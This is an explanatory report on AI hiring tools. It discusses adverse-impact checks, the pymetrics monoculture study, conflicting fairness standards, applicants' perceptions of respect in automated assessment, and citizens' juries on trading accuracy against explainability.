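Suppose a tool passes 30% of men and 21% of women. Dividing 21 by 30 gives 0.70, below 0.80, so the tool fails the check. It would have to pass at least 24% of women. The difference must also be too large to be a likely result of chance, which means the usual test statistic has to reach 1.96. In this example, the statistic would be only about 1.5 with 100 men and 100 women, but 4.6 with 1,000 of each.

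A failed check is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. An employer can also pass the check while treating applicants unfairly. The average racial gap that Kline and colleagues found gives a ratio of about 0.92, well above the threshold, even though employers treated equally good applicants differently because of their names.

### What happened when employers used one vendor's tool

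*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to real applicants, which audits with invented applicants can't show. It uses records from pymetrics, a company whose software assessed applicants through short online games. The records cover about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

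The games measured traits such as processing speed, planning and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees from random people in its database. Applicants whose results were similar enough to the employees' got a "recommend", and the rest, 42% on average, got a "do not recommend". The company tried to remove bias from each model before clients used it.

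When the researchers pooled all the applications, the tool passed the four-fifths check, recommending 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But Bommasani and colleagues point out that US guidelines apply to each job separately. When they checked job by job, the tool had an adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.6% of positions and on Asian applicants in 5.3%.

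Pooling results from different jobs can hide racial disparities. Suppose 100 Black and 100 White people apply for each of two jobs. The tool recommends 60 Black and 40 White applicants for a warehouse job, and 40 Black and 60 White applicants for a finance job. Each group gets 100 recommendations from 200 applications, so the totals look equal, but within each job one group's recommendation rate is only 0.67 times the other's. This matters for bias audits because New York City's official guidance appears, according to the researchers, to let auditors merge data from different employers.

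Around 26% of applications from Black applicants and 15% of those from Asian applicants went to positions where the hiring tool had an adverse impact on their group. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' own summary for general readers, gives these figures as percentages of applicants, but the paper reports that 31% of Black applicants and 19% of Asian applicants applied to at least one such position. If the tool had recommended both groups at the same rate as the most successful group in those jobs, about 41,000 more of their applications would have gone forward.

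Stanford HAI also says that the tools "increase racial bias", which goes further than the evidence. The study did not compare the tools with human recruiters filling the same jobs, so it can't show whether the employers would have done better or worse without the software. About 60% of applicants did not report their race, and the researchers had no independent measure of how good the applicants were. The results also may not apply to software that reads CVs. The results do show that a vendor can test its models for bias, report an acceptable overall result and still have many jobs with large racial gaps.

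### Rejected everywhere by the same tool

A prejudiced recruiter affects applicants to one employer, but when many employers buy software from the same vendor, a weakness in it can count against the same person repeatedly. Researchers call this an algorithmic monoculture.

At pymetrics this could happen in two ways. The company kept an applicant's game results for 330 days and reused them for any other job the person applied for in that time. Sometimes two employers used the same model, so the applicant was certain to get the same score from both. More often the models differed but gave weight to similar traits, so someone who did badly on one was likely to do badly on the next.

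Among people who applied for four jobs, the tool rejected 10% from all four. If each job had independently rejected the average 42% of applicants, only about 3% would have been rejected every time. Among people who applied for ten jobs, 4% were rejected from all ten, compared with about one in 6,000 if the decisions had been independent at that average rate. These comparisons are rough because some jobs are harder to get than others, but Bommasani and colleagues allowed for that and still found more repeated rejection than chance would explain.

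They contrast this with the Kline experiment, in which repeated rejection was no more common than expected by chance. That comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline and colleagues designed their fictitious applicants to be equally appealing, so there were no weak candidates for every employer to reject. Real applicants differ, and separate human recruiters might also have rejected some of the people whom pymetrics rejected everywhere. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether these people would have been good at the jobs.

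The tool did not shut anyone out completely. The researchers ran the game results of 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 models, and every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. But people don't apply for every job. In a simulation of people applying for a wider but still realistic range of jobs, they needed 25 applications to be almost certain of one recommendation, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent. Applicants who are recommended also still have to go through a human recruiter.

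Large language models could create the same problem on a bigger scale because many vendors build on the same few models. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) concludes that correlated biases in these models lead to unequal rates of exclusion in hiring.

### Three kinds of equality that can conflict

People who agree that hiring should be fair may want different things. One person may want the same rule applied to everyone. Another may want each group to be selected at the same rate, which is roughly what the four-fifths rule checks. A third may care most about errors, and want qualified women to be rejected no more often than qualified men. A tool often can't meet all three standards at once.

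Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women are qualified, perhaps because fewer of the women had access to the right training. A tool applies the same passing score to everyone. In both groups, it rejects 20% of the qualified applicants and passes 10% of the unqualified ones.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
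| **Same passing score** | | |
| Selected | 45 | 31 |
| Wrongful rejection rate | 20% | 20% |
| Unqualified applicants who pass | 10% | 10% |
| **Lower passing score for women** | | |
| Selected | 45 | 45 |
| Wrongful rejection rate | 20% | 0% |
| Unqualified applicants who pass | 10% | 21% |

With the same passing score, the error rates are equal, but 31 women pass compared with 45 men. That ratio of 0.69 fails the four-fifths check. To pass it, the employer lowers the passing score for women until 45 of them pass. The tool had missed only six qualified women, so at least eight of the 14 added must be unqualified. The selection rates are now equal, but the error rates are not, and men and women have different passing scores.

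Applying the same rule to everyone doesn't guarantee equal error rates either. If an employer rejects anyone with a career gap, and 5% of qualified men and 25% of qualified women have one, it wrongly rejects qualified women at five times the rate of qualified men. The conflict disappears only if both groups have the same proportion of qualified applicants and the tool is equally accurate for both.

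Human recruiters face the same conflict between kinds of equality, but they rarely have to write down which kind they prefer. With software, someone has to set the passing score, and researchers can measure the consequences. Comparing error rates assumes that the employer knows who is qualified. If the employer judges this from biased appraisals of past staff, a tool can have equal measured error rates across groups and still be unfair.

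### Are people less angry when software discriminates?

Bigman, Wilson and colleagues ran eight studies with participants in the United States, Britain and Norway for *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*. In the first study, 240 Americans read about discrimination against women by either an HR specialist or an algorithm that rated CVs from one to five stars. The story was based on the case of Amazon's hiring tool, which Amazon says it never used. Later studies measured how outraged people were and whom they held responsible.

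People were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, and less likely to hold the company responsible or legally liable. Bigman and colleagues attribute this to perceived motive, since people were less likely to think that an algorithm had acted out of prejudice. A company also got less credit for reducing gender inequality if its software had done it rather than its staff. In a study of more than 150 Norwegian technology workers, even those who said they knew more about AI were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did. People were more outraged by an algorithm's discrimination when they learned that its programmers were men at a company known for sexism, which gave them someone with a motive to blame.

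One of the same researchers also co-wrote *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022), which found the opposite. Across four studies with 1,252 participants, people thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a human who had done the same thing. The eight studies are the stronger evidence because they used more varied groups of people and measured outrage itself, but the conflict suggests that the result may depend on how researchers describe the case.

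The researchers also told participants in the eight studies that discrimination had taken place. A real applicant sees only a rejection and can't compare it with what happened to equally qualified people from another group. If people do react less strongly to biased software, an employer that uses it will face less public pressure than one whose managers discriminate in person, even though the software may affect far more applicants.

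## Does automated assessment treat applicants with less respect?

People rate assessment by software as less respectful than assessment by a person, even when describing job interviews they have had. The gap is wider for respect than for bias, so an employer could remove all bias from its tools and still face this complaint. It is harder to say whether the treatment really is less respectful, because people use "dignity" for several different complaints.

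Candidate dignity is an applicant's claim to attention and respect as an individual. Someone who says AI hiring tools violate it may mean that software reduces applicants to numbers or keywords, that nobody considers them as individuals, that nobody listens to them, or that the employer asks them for effort it does not return.

### How big the difference is

The most direct evidence comes from *What algorithmic evaluation fails to deliver* (Chun, De Cremer and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 197 Americans about a job interview they had in the previous 12 months. About half were interviewed by an AI and the rest by a person over Zoom. They rated how respectfully they were treated on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 3.91 for AI interviews and 4.61 for human ones.

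The two groups may have differed in other ways. People who got a job offer felt more respected. According to the paper's text, more of the AI group got an offer, but the paper's own correlations show the opposite. After the researchers allowed for offers, salary, and interview length and stage, the gap shrank by about a fifth but remained clear. They then surveyed 195 people whose interviews had involved both AI and human evaluators. They randomly assigned each person to recall one of the two, and the AI again scored lower.

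Most other experiments ask people to imagine a case. In *Applicants' Fairness Perceptions of Algorithm-driven Hiring Procedures*, Lavanchy, Reichert and colleagues asked online workers to imagine applying for a job where either a hiring manager or an algorithm screened the CVs. *When eliminating bias isn't fair*, by Newman, Fast and Harmon, tested decisions about existing staff, such as promotions and layoffs. An earlier experiment by Lee (2018) compared managers and algorithms on hiring and other decisions. Wang and colleagues cite it as evidence that perceived fairness depends on more than accuracy.

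The last column of this table gives the gap in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The two figures for Lavanchy and colleagues are approximations calculated from their published averages.

| Study | Who answered | What they rated | Software | Person | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chun and colleagues | 197 recent interviewees | Respect in a real interview (1–5) | 3.91 | 4.61 | 0.85 |
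| Chun and colleagues | 195 people who had both kinds of evaluator | Respect in a real interview (1–5) | 3.80 | 4.30 | 0.61 |
| Chun and colleagues | 403 Americans online | Respect in an imagined performance review (1–5) | 2.59 | 3.53 | 0.82 |
| Chun and colleagues | 198 Americans online | The same, with a senior executive as the person (1–5) | 3.04 | 3.49 | 0.37 |
| Lavanchy and colleagues | 249 online workers | Fairness of imagined CV screening (0–10) | 3.79 | 7.95 | About 1.8 |
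| Lavanchy and colleagues | 282 online workers | Fairness of imagined CV screening (0–10) | 3.48 | 7.24 | About 1.7 |
| Newman and colleagues | 199 online workers | Fairness of imagined promotions or layoffs (1–7) | 4.21 | 4.92 | 0.50 |
| Newman and colleagues | 1,654 university employees | Fairness of a new HR process (1–7) | 3.35 | 3.52 | 0.11 |
| Newman and colleagues | 197 students | Fairness of an imagined performance review (1–7) | 3.87 | 4.35 | 0.39 |

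In every study, people rated automated assessment as less respectful than human assessment, but the size of the gap varied widely. It was largest when online workers read a short story stressing that the hiring manager would not intervene. It was smallest when university employees, who knew that changes to HR were coming, read about a process that could plausibly apply to them. Imagined cases may therefore exaggerate the reaction, but they can't account for all of it, because the gap was also large among people recalling real interviews. Those people still rated their AI interviews nearly 4 out of 5 for respect, so it seems unlikely that most felt humiliated.

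People who think a hiring process is unfair may still be willing to apply. In the first experiment by Lavanchy and colleagues, participants who read about the algorithm thought the screening was much less fair than the other participants did, but were about as likely to say they would apply.

Across the four studies by Chun and colleagues, the average gap was 0.75 for respect and 0.35 for freedom from bias. The gap in respect remained after they allowed for how biased people thought the process was. When they instead allowed for how respectful people thought it was, AI no longer seemed more biased, and in one study it seemed less so. This supports their view that disrespect is a separate complaint from bias. However, people who gave the process a low score for respect usually gave it a low score for freedom from bias too, so some were probably judging the process as a whole.

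Unfamiliarity may explain part of the reaction. In the first study by Newman and colleagues, people rated how typical each way of making such decisions was, giving the algorithm 38 out of 100 and managers 67. Those who found a process more typical also thought it fairer. The belief that algorithms ignore qualities such as leadership still had an effect after allowing for this. Lavanchy and colleagues found much the same gap after allowing for how much people knew about AI. Newman and colleagues recount that engineers at Google rejected a plan to use algorithms for hiring and promotion, despite evidence that the algorithms were just as accurate. Those engineers understood algorithms well, though they may have wanted to keep the decisions for themselves.

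Some people prefer a machine's judgement. In *Grading by AI makes me feel fairer?*, college students tended to think AI graders were fairer than teachers, apparently because they saw the AI's marking as more transparent. This result may not carry over to hiring, because students usually know what an essay question is testing, whereas applicants often have to guess what an employer wants. But an applicant who dreads small talk or suspects that interviewers dislike their accent could easily prefer AI too, and some applicants do choose an AI interviewer when offered one.

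### Numbers and keywords

In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) interviewed 19 people in a small British city about imaginary cases in which a computer decided against someone on a matter such as a loan, insurance or a promotion. One participant complained that a decision was "simply reducing a human being to a percentage" and ignored the man's actual ability. Another thought it unfair to judge someone by comparing him with other people, because "he isn't the same person".

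Others were content with the computer's reasoning, particularly when it resembled their own or relied on what someone had done before. Binns and colleagues included no human decisions, so they can't show whether people would have accepted the same statistics from a manager.

Giving an applicant a score is not disrespectful in itself, since exams and many interview panels also produce marks. The complaint holds only if the score leaves out something relevant to the job that a better assessment would have used. Keyword filters do this. Lavanchy and colleagues describe how a filter might reject an applicant for a statistician's job who had written "numeric modeler" on the CV. In the 2021 survey of executives that Wang and colleagues cite, 88% agreed that qualified candidates were screened out because their CVs did not exactly match the job description. A language model can match job titles that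 mean the same thing, so this fault is becoming easier to fix.

In the first study by Newman and colleagues, participants expected an algorithm to consider more factors than managers would (about 7.5 compared with 6) and to weigh profits, hours and billing as heavily as managers would. But they thought it would give less weight to leadership, attitude and potential, and this belief accounted for some of the gap in perceived fairness.

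The study of university employees tested the effect of numerical criteria separately from the effect of using an algorithm. Newman and colleagues told some employees that the new process would consider profitability, hours worked and project completion rates, and told others that it would consider leadership skills, attitudes towards others and potential for growth. Either an HR team or an algorithm would apply these criteria. Employees thought the numerical criteria were less fair whoever applied them, and the type of criteria affected their views slightly more than whether the decision-maker was human (0.18 standard deviations compared with 0.11). Newman and colleagues also cite research from 2003 in which job candidates disliked structured recruitment, which follows a fixed procedure, when it made them feel like "a number". So the complaint about being treated as a number is partly about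 a style of management that predates AI hiring tools.

The objection to judging applicants by how similar people have performed holds only if doing so is wrong even when the prediction is accurate. A recruiter who favours a certain university because its graduates have done well at the firm makes the same kind of inference from much less data.

### Individual consideration

Many people believe that software will not notice what is distinctive about them. Lavanchy and colleagues asked participants whether the hiring manager or the algorithm could identify their unique characteristics. The answers accounted for 31% to 48% of the gap in perceived fairness, depending on the method of calculation.

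People expect a human assessor to consider them as individuals more than AI would, even when the human is not their direct supervisor. In the last study by Chun and colleagues, participants imagined a review by either AI or a senior executive who oversaw performance across a whole company. They rated the executive's review 3.23 out of 5 for considering their individual characteristics, compared with 2.74 for the AI's. Neither experiment establishes that this expectation causes the feeling of disrespect, because someone who dislikes the idea of AI assessment may give it low marks on every question.

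The complaint holds only if the applicant has some relevant quality that the software mishandles and a human recruiter would probably have noticed. The second condition often fails. Suppose 2,000 people apply for a job. Reading each application for ten minutes would take one recruiter 333 hours, or about nine working weeks. Few employers would pay for that, so recruiters skim, or search for the same keywords as the software. An applicant who imagines a thoughtful reader in place of the software probably would not have had one.

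The first condition is easier to meet, especially for people with unusual careers. *Shifting Paradigms* (Puttick, Rigotti and colleagues, 2025) reports on workshops in nine countries for BIAS, an EU-funded research project on fair recruitment. Participants gave examples of unfairness, such as a rejection caused by software misreading a CV. They also pointed out that a statistical model may treat an unusual candidate as an outlier when an employer might value exactly that person. Like the researchers who studied pymetrics, they worried that a single model would repeatedly reject the same kind of candidate.

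Puttick and colleagues built a prototype that tries to deal with this. It compares each applicant with past applicants on features such as education and experience, giving more weight to the features recruiters consider important. It then combines the decisions recruiters made on the closest matches. If even those matches are not very similar, the prototype has little basis for a recommendation and can flag the application for a person to review more carefully. The researchers admit that the prototype still depends on past decisions that may have been unfair.

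Individual consideration can also conflict with consistency, one of the main attractions of AI. A recruiter who overlooks one applicant's career gap after reading a moving cover letter has treated that applicant as an individual. Another applicant with the same gap and a less moving letter may reasonably call the decision unfair. Puttick and colleagues found that applicants want both the same process for everyone and a chance to show what they can do.

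### A chance to speak

An applicant can't argue with a CV filter. One interviewee told Binns and colleagues that with automated decisions "there's no sense of negotiation". The researchers considered using a standard question about whether people could express their views and feelings during the procedure, but dropped it, partly because people found the question hard to apply to a computer.

This complaint holds if applicants have something relevant to say and the process gives them no chance to say it. By that standard, an AI interview is better than a filter because it at least lets people talk. *When algorithms evaluate people* (Shen and Gao, 2026) describes AI video interviews as largely one-way and often without feedback, but newer systems ask follow-up questions and can request clarification.

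Letting people speak does not remove the objection, though. Newman and colleagues described to students a performance review in which employees recorded videos about their achievements and the difficulties they had overcome. Students thought the review less fair when an algorithm assessed the videos. They were also much more likely to expect that it would reduce them to a number and lose information about their work. Some people presumably don't think they have been heard unless a person listens to them.

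*Skin-Deep Bias* (Lau, Stark and colleagues, 2026) tested a more convincing AI interviewer, a lifelike avatar that greeted people by name and responded to their answers. In Britain, Germany and the United States, 215 people each had a spoken interview of about three minutes for an imaginary customer-support job. Before they heard the result, 73% said they would do another AI interview and 61% found AI acceptable in hiring. There was clearly no general revulsion, although the participants were paid volunteers with nothing at stake and nobody had a human interviewer for comparison.

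The avatar then rejected everyone with the same message. About half felt bad about the decision. One participant was surprised because the interviewer had "told me my answers were good". The researchers had fixed the result in advance and explained this afterwards, but an employer could create a similar problem by accident. If one model conducts the interview and another scores the transcript, the first can sound warm and encouraging without influencing the decision.

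The avatar's appearance also affected how people saw the process. Lau and colleagues used four avatars: a man and a woman who looked Black, and a man and a woman who looked White. Participants whose race differed from the avatar's were more likely to suspect that their ethnicity had affected their treatment, averaging 2.19 out of 5 compared with 1.82 for those whose race matched. Both averages are on the "disagree" side of the scale, so most people probably did not suspect this. Participants also thought the rejection was less fair if they shared only their race or only their gender with the avatar than if they shared both or neither. The researchers suggest that mixed signals lead to closer scrutiny, but the differences were small and they tested many outcomes, so this pattern could be due to chance.

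Race had no such effect on trust, which was high whether or not the avatar's race matched the participant's. But across White and Black participants together, the Black avatars got slightly higher average ratings for competence-related trust than the White ones (5.64 compared with 5.28 out of 7). Human interviewers also have a race and a gender, but an employer using avatars could give each applicant whichever face makes the process seem fairest, without making any decision fairer.

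Some interview software also tries to infer emotions from applicants' faces or voices. Lau and colleagues cite a study by Pyle and colleagues in which candidates experienced this as unjust, both as a procedure and in how it treated them personally. *Value Sensitive Design for Fair Online Recruitment* (He, Deng and colleagues, 2025) cites another study that found more negative attitudes towards algorithms that screen videos than towards those that screen CVs. Emotion analysis invites a particular objection because it assesses applicants' expressions while they answer questions. The objection is partly about accuracy, if a nervous face is a poor guide to how well someone will do the job, and partly about privacy, since applicants can choose their words more easily than their expressions. Human interviewers also form impressions from faces, often without realising it, but they don't usually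 record a score for each impression.

In the performance review the students considered, the manager or algorithm would assess employees' facial expressions, mood and honesty as well as what they said. The students' objection to the algorithm may therefore have been partly an objection to software that reads faces.

### Effort that employers do not return

In one of the experiments by Lavanchy and colleagues, a participant shortlisted by an algorithm felt that "the emotions I put into applying for the position were wasted" because a computer could not relate to them. People shortlisted by the algorithm thought the process was about as fair as people rejected by a human did.

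A live interview takes as much of the interviewer's time as the applicant's, which discourages employers from interviewing people they are unlikely to hire. A recorded interview removes that deterrent. Suppose an employer asks 500 applicants to record 20-minute interviews, and a recruiter watches only the 50 that the software rates highest. The applicants spend about 167 hours on the interviews, and nobody watches 150 of those hours.

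The complaint holds only if employers give applicants less in return than their effort reasonably deserves, and automation has made this worse. The first condition is often met when humans do the recruiting, as many applicants never get a reply. He and colleagues studied discussions of fairness in a Reddit forum for job seekers, starting from about 216,000 posts made between 2019 and 2023. Imbalance of power was one of the four main themes in the posts, which were about hiring in general, not only AI.

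The second part depends on how the employer uses the time it saves. With live interviews, the employer in the example might have seen only 50 people and rejected the other 450 on their CVs. Some of those 450 would probably rather have had the recorded interview. Software also makes it easy to reply to everyone with specific comments on their answers, so an employer that asks for a 20-minute recording and then doesn't reply has less excuse than a recruiter with 2,000 CVs to read. Applicants can also put in less effort now, and someone whose chatbot wrote the cover letter in a minute has a weaker claim to a careful reader.

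### What would still need a person

Better design could fix much of what people complain about. Software can recognise different words for the same skill, refer unusual applications to a recruiter, let applicants correct a misread CV, and give feedback after an interview. Employers can set shorter tests and stop using emotion analysis. All of these changes would help even applicants who don't mind whether a person is involved.

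Describing the software as more perceptive may not be enough to make it seem fairer. Lavanchy and colleagues told some participants that the algorithm could understand the meaning and nuances of a CV, and told others the same about the hiring manager. The gap in fairness ratings between the two narrowed by about 1.1 points out of 10, which could be due to chance, and it narrowed partly because ratings for the manager fell. The description also said that the manager would use information about existing employees' performance and skills, and participants may have wanted a more personal judgement.

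Design can't supply attention from another person, which is part of the human side of hiring that Pew's respondents mentioned so often. The lack of it is a valid complaint only if such attention matters even when it would not change the result. The experiments can't show how many people believe it does. Concern about individual qualities explained at most about half of the gap Lavanchy and colleagues found, and the rest could include a wish for human attention, distrust of the technology or unfamiliarity with it.

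Adding a person makes the process seem only somewhat fairer if software still does most of the assessment. In the first experiment by Lavanchy and colleagues, participants rated CV screening by a hiring manager with an algorithm's assistance 4.97 out of 10 for fairness, much closer to the algorithm alone (3.79) than to the manager alone (7.95). Newman and colleagues asked 189 people about four ways to set staff bonuses. People rated the two methods in which an algorithm set the bonuses, one of which let HR staff adjust the amounts by up to 10%, as less fair than the two in which HR staff set them, with or without an algorithm's advice. The gap was 0.47 standard deviations.

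An essay from the Prindle Institute (2026), an American ethics centre, argues that a person's presence is "merely performative" if their only justification for a decision is the algorithm's output.

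## Would people give up accuracy to get an explanation?

Many people would accept a less accurate hiring tool if it explained its decisions. In 2019, two British citizens' juries each spent five days on this question, and 27 of the 36 jurors rejected a recruitment system that was right 95% of the time but gave no reasons. Only five of them rejected such a system for diagnosing strokes. A later survey found a similar but weaker difference. Employers may not have to make this choice, because explainable tools are not always less accurate.

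### What an employer can tell applicants

"Transparency" in hiring can mean several things. Employers can disclose that AI is assessing applicants. They can describe in general what the tool considers, for example that it compares skills and experience with the job description. They can also tell an applicant why the tool rejected her, for example that it found no forklift licence on her CV.

Disclosure helps people decide whether to apply. A general account of how the tool works helps them prepare and lets outsiders question whether the criteria make sense. But an applicant who knows that the tool considers experience still doesn't know whether her experience was the problem. To find out, she needs the reasons for her own rejection, which might also reveal that the software misread her CV. Most Americans in the Rutgers survey wanted disclosure, which doesn't have to include reasons.

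### Two juries, three systems

The ICO and a patient-safety research centre at the University of Manchester commissioned the juries to inform official guidance on explaining AI decisions. The Jefferson Center, the American organisation that developed citizens' juries, ran these juries with a British social enterprise, first in Coventry and a week later in Manchester. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports the votes and the jurors' reasons.

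The organisers chose two juries of 18 people from 451 applicants. They matched them to the English population on age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and comfort with fully automated decisions. Of the 36 jurors, 23 said they were not very or not at all comfortable with more decisions being fully automated. Each juror received £500. Thirty-two had answered an advert on a job website, so they may have had more recent experience of applying for jobs than most people.

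The jurors heard from experts for two days, including one who argued for accuracy and one who argued for explanations. They then spent two days on four cases: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, shortlisting job applicants for a private company, and choosing offenders for a rehabilitation programme instead of prosecution. For each case, they discussed the same three systems in small groups and then voted anonymously. The ICO's *Project explAIn Interim report* (2019) gives the accuracy figures.

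| System | Accuracy | Explanation | Stroke | Kidney | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert system, which follows rules that people wrote | 75%, below human experts | Full | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| Random forest, which combines many simple decision trees | 85%, equal to human experts | Partial | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| Deep learning, which uses a large neural network | 95%, above human experts | None | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |

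A "full" explanation let someone trace the system's reasoning from start to end. A "partial" one identified the important factors but not how they affected the result. The most popular recruitment system therefore offered something closer to a general account of the method than to reasons for an individual decision.

The two cities voted much alike in the other three cases but not on recruitment. In Coventry, 14 of the 18 jurors chose the middle system, three chose the most accurate and one chose the fully explained one. Manchester split evenly, with six votes for each, so the overall majority for the middle system comes entirely from Coventry. Both juries had the same facilitators and heard the same evidence, so the difference must come from who the jurors were or how their discussions went. Jurors who argue together for a week also influence one another, so their votes are more like two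 results than 36. In both cities, most jurors chose one of the other two systems over the most accurate one, by 15 votes to three in Coventry and 12 to six in Manchester.

### Why jurors accepted more mistakes

Jurors put little emphasis on accuracy in recruitment because they did not think there was necessarily one best person for a job. They also thought that better matching would mainly help recruitment companies' reputations, without necessarily benefiting applicants. The first reason makes sense for an employer, because if ten applicants could do the job well, the firm is not harmed whichever one the tool picks. But each qualified person the tool wrongly rejects has lost a chance, however good the successful candidate is. The lack of a single best candidate is therefore a better reason not to worry about the exact order of a shortlist than to tolerate wrongful rejections.

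Jurors also wanted applicants to be able to learn from an explanation. One said that an explanation "gives me motivation to improve and hone my skills for the future", and another thought feedback would help employers and the economy too. But in the medical cases, some jurors saw little use for an explanation because patients could not change the factors behind the decision.

The middle system was not well suited to this purpose. A group in Coventry pointed out that it might tell applicants they had missed the essential criteria without telling them which ones. Fourteen jurors said it would matter little or not at all if the recruitment system gave almost no explanation, but only nine voted for the system that gave none. So at least five jurors chose a less accurate system even though they did not much mind going without an explanation. They may have distrusted deep learning, worried about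 bias or chosen the middle system as a compromise.

Concern about bias was another reason to want explanations. One juror thought the middle system would let people find and correct biases. Another suspected that both of the more accurate systems would repeat historical bias, and that searching for a "high flyer" would overlook honesty and attitude. The RSA, a British charity, found a similar worry about unexplained hiring decisions in its own citizens' jury. Other jurors considered the more accurate systems fairer because they would analyse every applicant's data in the same way.

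An explanation of one decision is poor evidence of whether a hiring tool is biased, because it doesn't show how the tool treated other applicants. A full account of the tool's rules would help more, since anyone could see a rule that penalised career gaps.

On the last day, jurors considered when AI decisions need an explanation, and none thought that they always do. Most placed less importance on explanations where a human would not usually give one, and only one juror thought that AI should be held to a higher standard in such cases. HERC's *Citizens Juries on Explainable AI*, a summary from the Manchester researchers, reports the same majority view. If employers applied that principle to CV screening, many could avoid explaining anything, because human recruiters often send a standard rejection or no reply, though the jurors were presumably thinking of recruiters who give reasons.

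The ICO presented the findings to people who build, buy or advise on AI systems. Some agreed that AI should give the kind of explanation a human would. Others wanted a higher standard for AI, arguing that people often give explanations that make themselves look good and don't accurately describe how they decided.

### How the design may have affected the votes

The organisers invented the accuracy figures to give jurors a clear choice. The ICO acknowledges that the exercise may have overemphasised accuracy and left out how systems can fail in unfamiliar conditions. It also says the questions may have encouraged jurors to think of the majority who get a correct decision rather than the minority who get a wrong one. Both problems would have made the most accurate system more attractive, which may help explain why jurors favoured it so strongly in the medical cases but can't explain why they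 rejected it for recruitment.

The choice of witnesses is a more serious problem for the comparison between medicine and hiring. In the medical cases, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and from someone who supported stroke patients. In the recruitment case, they heard from recruitment agency staff but not from a rejected applicant. A rejected applicant might have moved votes towards explanation by asking for feedback, or towards accuracy by saying that being wrongly rejected was worse than not knowing why.

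*Researching Public Trust in Datafication* (Kennedy, Steedman and Jones, 2022) argues that no choice of experts or facilitators is neutral and that every jury's conclusions partly reflect who informed it. That is a reason to compare juries with other evidence rather than dismiss them. In *Accuracy and Explainability in Artificial Intelligence*, McGrath (2021) reread these juries' findings with more attention to ambivalence and to different forms of explanation, and argued that they could support other conclusions. The votes do contain signs of ambivalence. In the kidney case, 13 jurors thought it at least fairly important to explain the decision, but only three chose a system that would, so at least ten gave up an explanation they wanted.

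A single accuracy figure also doesn't show which mistakes a tool makes. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and 50 are qualified. A tool that rejects everyone is 95% accurate, because it is right about the 950 unqualified applicants, but it wrongly rejects all 50 qualified ones. Someone who would give up ten points of accuracy for an explanation might answer differently if the added errors were all wrongful rejections.

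### What larger surveys find

People who call explanations important don't always choose them when they have to give something up. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain. In one, 261 Americans rated how important it was for AI to be explainable in five uses, including hiring. Their average rating fell slightly as the AI became more accurate, but it was still at least 3.7 out of 5 when the AI was right 90% of the time.

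In another of these studies, 1,344 Americans considered the same five uses and moved a slider between an AI that was completely accurate but could not be explained and one that was completely explainable but "not at all accurate". On average they leaned towards accuracy, and a little more so when the stakes were high.

This preference for accuracy seems to contradict the juries, but it was weak. In the published statistics, the average answer was only about a quarter of a standard deviation from the middle of the slider, and it combined hiring with uses such as allocating vaccines and rescuing people after hurricanes. The slider also favoured accuracy, because explanations from an AI that is not at all accurate are of little use, whereas the jurors' fully explained system was still right three times out of four. Nussberger and colleagues add that they defined accuracy as making fewer mistakes,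 which may have made it sound more valuable.

A closer comparison is *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*, by Hunsicker, König and Langer. They asked 468 people, mostly in Britain, to choose between systems that matched the juries' options in accuracy and degree of explanation. Each person chose on behalf of an organisation in one field: hiring, medicine, credit or criminal justice. The survey percentages in this table are approximations calculated from the published statistical model.

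| Who chose | 75% accurate, full explanation | 85% accurate, partial explanation | 95% accurate, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juries, recruitment | 19% | 56% | 25% |
| Hunsicker and colleagues, hiring | 37% | 34% | 29% |
| Juries, stroke diagnosis | 0% | 14% | 86% |
| Hunsicker and colleagues, eye disease | 24% | 33% | 43% |

For hiring, nearly the same share of people chose the most accurate system in both studies, even though the jurors deliberated for days and the survey took about seven minutes. That makes the juries' main finding on recruitment more believable. The medical results differ much more. The jurors considered stroke, which is an emergency, while the survey asked about predicting the risk of an eye disease, so respondents may have felt they had time for an explanation. The jurors had also heard from people close to patients.

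Hunsicker and colleagues tested whether wording changes the choice. Half the participants read that the systems were accurate in 75%, 85% or 95% of cases, and the other half read that the systems made errors in 25%, 15% or 5%. The researchers expected the error figures to push people towards the most accurate system. The results were in that direction, but the difference could easily be due to chance. However, participants who read about accuracy trusted the system they had chosen more than those who read about errors, by 0.18 points on a five-point scale. An employer could therefore make a tool seem slightly more trustworthy by reporting its accuracy rate instead of its error rate.

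People who generally trust automated systems were more likely to choose accuracy, while those who enjoy exploring how technology works were more likely to choose an explanation.

These participants chose on behalf of an organisation, and people who would be judged by the tool may choose differently. Wang and colleagues asked American job seekers which system they would prefer to be judged by. A "meaningful explanation" made a system 12.8 percentage points more likely to be chosen, while cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% made it 28.5 points more likely.

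"Accuracy" may also have a broader meaning for the public than for engineers. Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, asked 777 Americans about automated decisions in hiring and three other fields. One question offered tools that were less accurate the less they favoured brunettes. The study did not test explanations, but participants tended to regard an unfair result as an inaccurate one. Some people who choose accuracy over explanation may therefore believe they are also choosing fairness.

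### Does an employer have to choose?

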